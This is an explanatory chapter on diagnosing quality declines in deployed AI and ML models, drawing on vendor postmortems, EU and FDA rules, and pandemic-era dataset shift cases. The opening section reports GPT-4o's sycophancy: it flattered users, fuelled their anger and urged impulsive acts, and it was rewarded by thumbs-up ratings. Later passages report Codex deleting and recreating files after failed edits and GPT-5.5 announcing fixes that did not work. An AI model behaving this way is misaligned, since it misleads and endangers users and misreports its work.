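On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

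OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

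OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The two accounts are compatible, but neither includes measurements of sycophancy or results from removing the changes one at a time, so it remains unclear how much each change contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it.

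OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The update reached everyone on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid making the service unstable or introducing new problems. On 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman posted that it was complete for free users but not for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

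This was a fault in the model's weights, since the new version gave worse answers to the same kinds of question. A replay would have shown that the answers had changed, but the new version would probably have scored higher if OpenAI had graded the answers by whether users liked them. The model passed the A/B test, which was in effect a canary release. A larger trial with the same measure would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

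A more specific test might have caught the problem. For example, OpenAI could have had both versions answer questions in which the user describes a bad plan, and counted how often each version praised the plan. It could also have treated the testers' doubts as evidence of a fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a faulty release could harm many people, and even a modest probability of a fault could have justified a delay.

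OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to doing this even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. Businesses that build on the model can check these announcements when their own applications start behaving oddly.

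### Duties under the EU AI Act

The law can require an operator to suspend a system even if suspending it would cost more than keeping it running. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The credit scoring entry excludes fraud detection, so the bank's fraud model would probably not count as high-risk.

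The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys a model from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A company that builds a model for its own use can be both.

Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to ignore or reverse its outputs and to stop it in a safe state. Cutting the power alone would not safely stop a car on a freeway.

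According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system as the provider instructs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A competence gap could trigger the duty to suspend, because the duty doesn't depend on finding a fault. The text makes no allowance for the consequences of a needless suspension. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's internal governance rules.

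Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs give them inputs to replay, but six months may be too short to measure accuracy. Consumer credit labels can take one to three years to arrive, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months could not match them to the model's inputs.

Providers have a separate duty to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, in proportion to its risks (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*). They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025).

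Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first, which matters because a diagnosis that depends on labels may take longer than 15 days.

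Article 73 also requires providers to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This applies to investigations, so it probably doesn't prevent an emergency rollback to stop harm. An experiment on live traffic, such as returning half of it to the old version, is less clearly allowed without telling them first. Before changing anything, a provider should save the suspect version's weights, prompts, settings and logs, and contact the authorities early.

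The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, only one of them, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 weren't postponed and took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*.

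| Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make it possible for people to override and stop the system (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it may be dangerous, and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer | The same two dates |
| Monitor performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
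| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The August 2026 date may have little practical effect for now, because the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator who retrains a model after the high-risk rules start to apply will need to check whether the new version's design has changed significantly.

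Providers also have little official detail on what a monitoring plan should contain. In the same amendment, the European Union dropped its plan for a compulsory template. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### US rules for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, but its advice on monitoring these devices in use is still a draft. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's main recommendation that manufacturers should "in general" have a plan for identifying and responding to changes in performance after a device goes on sale. The draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is labeled "nonbinding" and "not for implementation", and the final version will also be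 a recommendation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FDA listed finishing the draft among its priorities for the next 12 months.

Older rules do bind manufacturers. Under the FDA's medical device reporting regulation, they generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. This duty begins when a manufacturer learns of a particular event, so a gradual loss of accuracy that nobody has connected to a patient's injury could go unreported for a long time. A monitoring plan is meant to catch that kind of problem.

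The FDA is still collecting views on how such monitoring should work. It has asked for comments on performance measures, the use of expert reviewers and sources of data on patients' outcomes, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. It asked about monitoring after sale again in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). For now, a hospital that wants a vendor to watch for declining accuracy and to restrict or roll back a failing model within a set time should write those terms into the contract.

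## Investigations after users said a language model had got worse

Users of chatbots and coding assistants often say that a model has got worse since its release. These complaints sometimes reach the operator before any alarm goes off, but they seldom identify a cause. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic investigated two waves of complaints and OpenAI investigated one. Both times, Anthropic found faults serious enough to explain many of the complaints. OpenAI found some small faults and a change in how people were using its product.

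### Anthropic's three bugs, August to September 2025

Three overlapping bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025, according to the company's own account (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

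Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own software, so a bug can affect one kind without affecting the others.

The earliest bug was in routing. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, the router sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

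Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted, and some of them got poor answers repeatedly. Most users had no misrouted messages, so two people could send the same prompts on the same day and give conflicting but accurate reports of whether Claude had got worse.

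The date of the spike was misleading. An engineer who listed recent changes would have suspected the one on 29 August. Undoing it would have brought the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests back down to about 0.8% and reduced complaints, but the routing error would have remained. Comparing the sales channels would have been more informative, because a fault in the weights would have affected customers of all three. The misrouted share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

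On 25 August, a configuration mistake on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The mistake affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled it back.

The remaining bug was in the step that picks each token. Claude's software takes the most likely tokens in order until their combined probability reaches a limit, typically 99% or 99.9%, and then picks one of them at random. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it could drop the most likely token.

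Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 97%, and the wrong words share the other 3%. The software should pick a wrong word 3 times in 100, but if it drops the right word, it picks a wrong one every time.

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024, when its engineers noticed that the service sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and traced the problem to rounding. The models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, was converting some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Near 10, the 16-bit format can hold only multiples of 1/16, so 10.01 and 10.02 both become 10. Two tokens could therefore tie in one step but not in another, and the most likely one could be dropped.

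On 26 August 2025, the engineers rewrote this part of the software. They believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

All three problems were faults in the deployed system, so replay was the right check, but Anthropic's tests on fixed questions didn't show what users described. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding assistant that writes a broken line may run the code, read the error message and correct the line. The final answer then passes the test, although the user has waited longer for it.

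Averaging over all servers also hides a routing fault. Suppose accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on misrouted requests (Anthropic hasn't published the real figure). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points, and detecting that would take nearly 300,000 graded questions, even if both versions answered the same ones. Fewer than 50 would be enough if they were sent directly to each group of servers. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which is the right remedy as long as it reports the results separately for each group of servers.

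The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before and after it. Turning on debugging tools could also make the fault disappear.

Privacy rules slowed the search further. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. So engineers couldn't simply collect a few hundred bad answers and look for what they had in common. These rules are worth keeping, and some checks don't need anyone to read a conversation. For example, a program can count Thai characters in answers to English prompts, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

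The company also had no reliable way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its servers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately link them to that day's traffic change.

Anthropic diagnosed the problem in stages, and stopping at the first bug would have left others running. On 9 September, it announced in the incident log *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found and resolved two separate bugs and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs. Three days later, it added that one of the two bugs had also affected Opus 3.

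InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code on its own. He also complained that Anthropic's planned improvements relied on more evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug. A slower, exact method of finding the most likely tokens already existed, so a test could have compared its results with those of the faster, approximate method on millions of random lists of numbers, without prompting Claude. The test would have had to run on TPUs with realistic batch sizes. Anthropic later found that the exact method was no longer much slower and switched to it.

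Unit tests would have helped less with the routing error, where the trouble was which server got the request.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex, October 2025

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. Complaints about it increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed a problem at first. OpenAI still had a group of engineers spend a week solely on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

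The company first made the system easier to investigate. It extended the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the same setup as customers. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a behaviour on for only some users, and began removing another 80. Sixty independent switches allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to test.

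To look for bad hardware, OpenAI's team trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from hour to hour, based on details such as their software version, operating system, plan, time of day and the servers that handled their requests. A link between certain servers and lower retention can mislead, because the people on those servers may differ from other users, so the team also ran the same tests on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, the retention data gave some support to that result, and OpenAI stopped using those machines.

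Some users reported that Codex switched languages mid-sentence, for instance from English to Korean. The engineers traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that limits which tokens the model can choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. OpenAI estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, someone who starts 80 sessions a month could have nearly a one in five chance of seeing it at least once that month.

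Compaction was an early theme in users' feedback. When a conversation has almost filled the space available to the model, Codex has the model summarize the conversation, clears it and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance dropped as the number of compactions in a session rose. A growing share of sessions also used compaction.

A change like this can lower average performance without any new fault. Suppose Codex succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 65% of those with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, overall success falls from 78.5% to 75.5%. Operators could find the reason by splitting the fall by kind of session, as in the fourth check, but not by replaying last month's sessions.

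OpenAI changed the software to avoid making summaries of summaries, and added a warning that long conversations could make the model less accurate. These changes should reduce the loss, but they don't restore everything a summary leaves out.

Codex's users had also connected more outside tools through MCP, a standard for linking tools to models. The amount of text and number of turns per session stayed fairly steady, so longer conversations don't explain the rise in compaction. Tibo suggests that new features, including compaction itself, encouraged some of the changes in behaviour, which would mean that product changes led to part of the shift in inputs.

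Two other complaints came from the model's behavior. When an edit to a file failed, it sometimes deleted and recreated the file, which could lose work if something interrupted it halfway. Users also said that Codex had become slow. Its average response time had improved, but in a few of the sessions they sent in, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which made those sessions slow.

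The team ruled out several other explanations for the reported decline. It tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, two months of changes to the prompt, and the effect of turning on web search. It also reviewed more than 100 code changes to the service that passes requests to the model, and compared the exact tokens that different versions had sent over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, which further analysis showed did no harm.

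Tibo concludes that no single large problem was behind a consistent decline. This is the clearest mixed case of the three. The language switching was a fault, and rolling back the sampling code could have fixed it. The losses after compaction were mostly a competence gap that more users were running into, so going back to an earlier model might not have helped. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how much each cause contributed, so the small faults may have accounted for many of the complaints or very few.

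### How quickly the use of a coding agent changes

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, doubling about every nine weeks. Growth was fastest outside the original audience of software developers.

The work also became harder. The researchers had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person.

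| Individual users who sent at least one task of this length | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These estimates come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts, and only from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The shares would also rise if people sent more requests, since one long task is enough for a user to be counted. The change is still too large to ignore when choosing a reference period, because a replay set drawn from December's requests would contain very few of the day-long tasks that a quarter of users were sending by May.

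A service whose user base grew fivefold would get five times as many complaints even if each user were as satisfied as before. Operators should therefore divide complaints by the number of active users, or preferably by the number of tasks, before treating an increase as a warning.

The figures cover the first half of 2026, so they can't show what caused the complaints of October 2025. But they make it plausible that a coding agent's users can change a lot during a single investigation.

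### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in March 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely depending on when people used the program and which features they relied on. The timing of the three changes that caused the symptoms helps to explain this. A lower default for reasoning effort was in place from 4 March to 7 April, a caching bug from 26 March to 10 April, and a system prompt instruction to write briefly from 16 to 20 April. The first two overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was present for about six days in mid-April.

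With effort set to high, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change.

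Replaying prompts could have measured the loss, but only if they were run through Claude Code with the settings a customer would get. Sending the same prompts directly to the model at high effort would have shown no difference. The staff knew the cause from the first day, but they had misjudged how much users would mind and learned this from the users' reactions.

The caching bug was an ordinary programming error. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can refer to the reasons for its previous edits. The service caches recent conversations to make the next request cheaper, and removes them from the cache after a period of inactivity. Anthropic intended to delete old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. Instead, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the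 session.

By the tenth request after the break, Claude should have had ten blocks of reasoning, assuming it added one per turn, but it had only one. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users said it was forgetful and repetitive and used tools in odd ways.

Some users also reported that they were reaching their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic believes this had the same cause, because each deletion changed the conversation and the service could no longer reuse the cached copy. A weaker model wouldn't by itself lower the share of requests served from the cache, so a fall in that share would have pointed to the code that handles conversation history.

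Anthropic's staff didn't notice the bug in their own use of the program at first, for two unrelated reasons. They were running an internal experiment with how the server queued messages, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the customers' version. The faulty change had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

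A test that replayed a long session with a simulated pause of more than an hour should have exposed the bug, if it ran in an affected version of the program. Most automated tests finish in minutes, so they don't include such a pause unless someone adds one. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version the public uses.

The company also had two of its models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

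The last change came on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Because the new model tended to write at length, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. The instruction also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though users who noticed worse results that week could easily have blamed the new model.

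Engineers found the effect by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A drop on one test out of many can be luck, and the company didn't publish the number of questions or a margin of error, but a similar drop in two models makes luck less likely. Removing one sentence from a prompt takes little work and is easy to reverse, so fairly weak evidence was enough to justify the change.

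Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also gradually release any changes that might make the model less capable.

### Complaints about OpenAI's models in 2026

In May 2026, users of Codex said that GPT-5.5 had got worse. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes two posts by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. Sottiaux wrote on 15 May that the team was investigating, and announced the next day that it had fixed "two issues that could explain this degradation" over the previous 48 hours or so. OpenAI reset users' limits but never said what the issues were. The quick repair suggests there was a real fault, but outsiders can't tell which check found it or whether it accounted for all the complaints.

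Later in the year, users made similar complaints in an OpenAI forum thread titled *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*. They said the model ignored instructions, got stuck and announced fixes that didn't work. Support replied that a recent fix had addressed the issue. Several users answered that it hadn't, and were asked in another reply to reproduce the problem in a new session and send in the session ID. The thread doesn't establish a cause.

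One user in the thread asked a competing model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, to review GPT-5.5's work, and took its criticism as confirmation that GPT-5.5 had got worse. The review may well have been right about the code, but it couldn't show a decline, because nobody had asked Opus 4.8 to review similar work from a month earlier. In another forum thread, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, someone more usefully asked whether the documentation in the user's project had recently grown, which would mean the model was getting different inputs.

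In September, users began complaining within days of the release of GPT-6 Astra. A user-submitted article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that Chinese-speaking users thought they were the worst affected and that many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model. The article blamed a shortage of computing power but gave no measurements. OpenAI updated its app on 15 September, and some users said the update helped but did not fix the problem. Reports of improvement after an update are weak evidence, because users expect it to help and their tasks differ from day to day.

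The article recommended a web page that tries to identify the model from three random challenges, such as picking a number. The test by Miao and colleagues uses the same idea but needs 250 answers. Three challenges are too few to establish much about whether OpenAI had substituted another model.

### Do users just expect more?

Many people attribute these complaints to rising expectations. A new model impresses its first users, who then give it harder work and start to notice its mistakes. The Codex figures support part of this explanation, since people did take on much longer tasks. The explanation also fits the complaints that continued after OpenAI and Anthropic made their repairs.

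Chance also contributes to these complaints. If a model completes 80% of tasks, a user who gives it ten in a week has about a 3% chance of seeing it fail at least five. Among a million such users, around 33,000 would have a week that bad even though the model had not changed. Some would post about it, and others who had a bad week would agree.

Higher expectations can't explain why Thai characters appeared in an English answer or why a subscriber's allowance ran out faster. In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic's users were right that something had broken, while its tests showed little or nothing. After the second episode, Anthropic wrote that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems.

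The three detailed accounts also don't show that most waves of complaints have a fault behind them. They are not a fair sample, because companies have more reason to publish an investigation when it finds something. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* is especially useful because OpenAI published it without having found one large cause.

The pattern of complaints can help operators tell a fault from rising user expectations. If expectations are rising, complaints should increase gradually, at about the same rate on every server and in every version of the product. A fault is more likely if complaints jump on a particular day or come mostly from one version, chip or cloud service. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back shows the limits of this method, because everyone received the same version and many users liked it.

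Specific complaints are more useful than general ones. "It forgets what it was doing after I come back from lunch" describes a condition that an engineer can reproduce, while "It feels less intelligent" is compatible with every explanation. Operators can help make reports specific by automatically attaching the time, software version and server. When users submit a conversation as feedback, staff can read it without opening everyone else's.

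User reports can't show how common a problem is, because the people who send them aren't a random sample. They are more useful for finding a symptom for the operator to count across all sessions. If the count is close to zero, and replays on every group of servers match earlier results, the operator should next look at how people's tasks have changed.

The table gives the repair time from the start of each problem, where the company published the dates.

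| Cause | Share affected | Time to repair | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2025: requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days to the fix, 44 until it reached every service | User reports helped; the same test on each group of servers would have shown it |
| Claude 2025: corrupted output | Not published | 3 days for Opus 4 and 4.1, 8 for Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
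| Claude 2025: compiler error | Not published | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | A small program that reproduced the wrong result |
| Codex 2025: slightly worse older hardware | Not published | Start not published; OpenAI removed the machines | The same tests on each type of hardware |
| Codex 2025: sampling bug | Under 0.25% of sessions | Start not published; repair due within days of the report | Reports of answers that changed language |
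| Codex 2025: more compaction and more complex setups | Rising, but not published | No complete repair; better summaries and a warning | Usage trends, and tests by number of compactions |
| Claude Code 2026: lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 users who kept the default, which was most of them | 34 days | Users' stated preference for better answers |
| Claude Code 2026: deleted reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour's break; share not published | 15 days | Users' reproducible examples |
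| Claude Code 2026: brevity instruction | Users of three models; share not published | 4 days | A 3% drop on one test, found by removing prompt lines one at a time |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026: two undisclosed issues | "Some users" | About two days | Not published |

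## Deployed models that met a changed world

In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital wards and supermarket shelves within weeks, while the models hospitals and grocery services relied on stayed the same. Operators knew without a replay that the inputs were new, but they still had to find out whether their models could handle them.

### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores patients for signs of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses there complained of too many alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off.

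In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the extra alerts spurious. They say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. A feverish patient who would probably have had a bacterial infection in January might well have had COVID-19 in April.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

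| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

One week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had risen, although the number of alerts had fallen slightly. Hospitals were cancelling planned operations, and most of the patients who stayed away wouldn't have set off an alert. The drop in patients explains only part of the later rise. Three weeks after the first case, there were 3,525 fewer patients than three weeks before it. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%,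 but it rose to 21%. The 410 additional alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual or had a different illness.

Neither paper measured whether the alerts were correct. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both. The later paper is more cautious, treating a decline in the model's performance as one possible explanation and noting that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward.

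Some of the extra alerts were probably right. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2% of stays by patients who tested positive. In the first months, 33.4% of patients with this kind of sepsis died, compared with about 14.5% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, which is treated mainly with antibiotics, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. An alert could therefore correctly flag a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment. Whether the model was still performing depends on whether the hospital wanted it to identify patients in danger or to prompt the right treatment.

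The better argument for switching off the sepsis model is that it hadn't been doing much good before the pandemic, so a pause would do little harm. In Michigan's own data from 2018 and 2019, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff hadn't already noticed, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only the data from before a patient's tests or treatment.

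Going back to an earlier version wouldn't have helped, because no version from before the pandemic had learned from COVID-19 patients. The committee could have learned more by reviewing the records of 100 randomly chosen patients with alerts, which would have measured the share of correct alerts to within about 10 percentage points. The hospital may not have had the doctors to spare for this in April 2020.

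Finlayson and colleagues also give hospitals a checklist of causes to look for, grouped into changes in technology, patients and settings, and behaviour. They call all of these "dataset shift", including a software update that redefines a field in the patient's record. Such an update is a pipeline fault, so the hospital should correct the field instead of retraining the model.

### A simulation in seven Toronto hospitals

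At Michigan, nurses reported the problem. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hospital could notice such changes without waiting for complaints or outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards in Toronto. Each day, their model estimated whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on records up to 2018, then ran it on records from 2019 and 2020 as if it were in service.

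Their detector compared the model's output probabilities in two sets of patients, much like the best method in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. It found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues had cited this change as an example of what can disrupt a model.

The detector did respond when another hospital began doing fewer of two other blood tests, D-dimer and BNP. These changes lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The patients themselves may not have changed, but an operator who saw only the alarm could easily have attributed it to a new kind of patient.

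The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. When they used a window that covered only the latest 14 days, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. A longer window would have mixed those weeks with quieter ones.

Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule, and it worked best with the latest 60 days of data. Training for too long made the model lose older patterns it had learned.

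The researchers report that these updates raised the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, yet elsewhere in the paper it scores between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diagnoses. The researchers also chose the retraining settings by comparing results in the simulation, which tends to overstate how well the chosen settings perform. Retraining plausibly helped, but the study isn't good evidence of how much.

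### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart's customers order groceries in an app, and a shopper collects them from a store. The company can't see the shelves, so a model predicts whether the shopper will find each item. The predictions became worse from mid-March 2020, as people stockpiled toilet paper, wipes and staple foods. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the company's evaluation measure for the model fell from 93% to 61%.

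It isn't entirely clear what that figure measured. Vanian calls it the accuracy of a metric for how many items shoppers find. Instacart's technology chief, Mark Schaaf, told VentureBeat of a drop of nearly 30% in the share of ordered items that shoppers found, which may be the same decline. That share depends on what stores have in stock as well as on the model. If stores run out of toilet paper and the app still lists it, the share falls even if the model has correctly predicted that the shopper probably won't find any.

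The model did get worse, though. Instacart later wrote in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* that the gap between predicted and actual availability had widened because the model couldn't keep up with the changes in stock. This was concept drift, since a pack of toilet paper in the same store on the same weekday was now much less likely to be in stock.

The company's main remedy was to train the model on more recent data. Vanian says the company went from using several weeks of data to at most ten days, and from scoring items every three hours to every hour. Schaaf instead says it went from 30 days of data to a week, sometimes three days, and from scoring every two hours to every hour.

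Averaging over fewer days reveals a change sooner. Suppose shoppers used to find an item 95% of the time and now find it 40% of the time. Ten days after the change, the 30-day average is still 77%, while the ten-day average is 40%. The shorter average is also noisier. With five shopper reports a day, ten days provide 50 reports instead of 150, and the margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 14.

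Retraining could work this quickly because shoppers provided labels the same day by marking items as found or not found. Rolling back would have made things worse, since an older version would have been trained only on data from when shelves were full.

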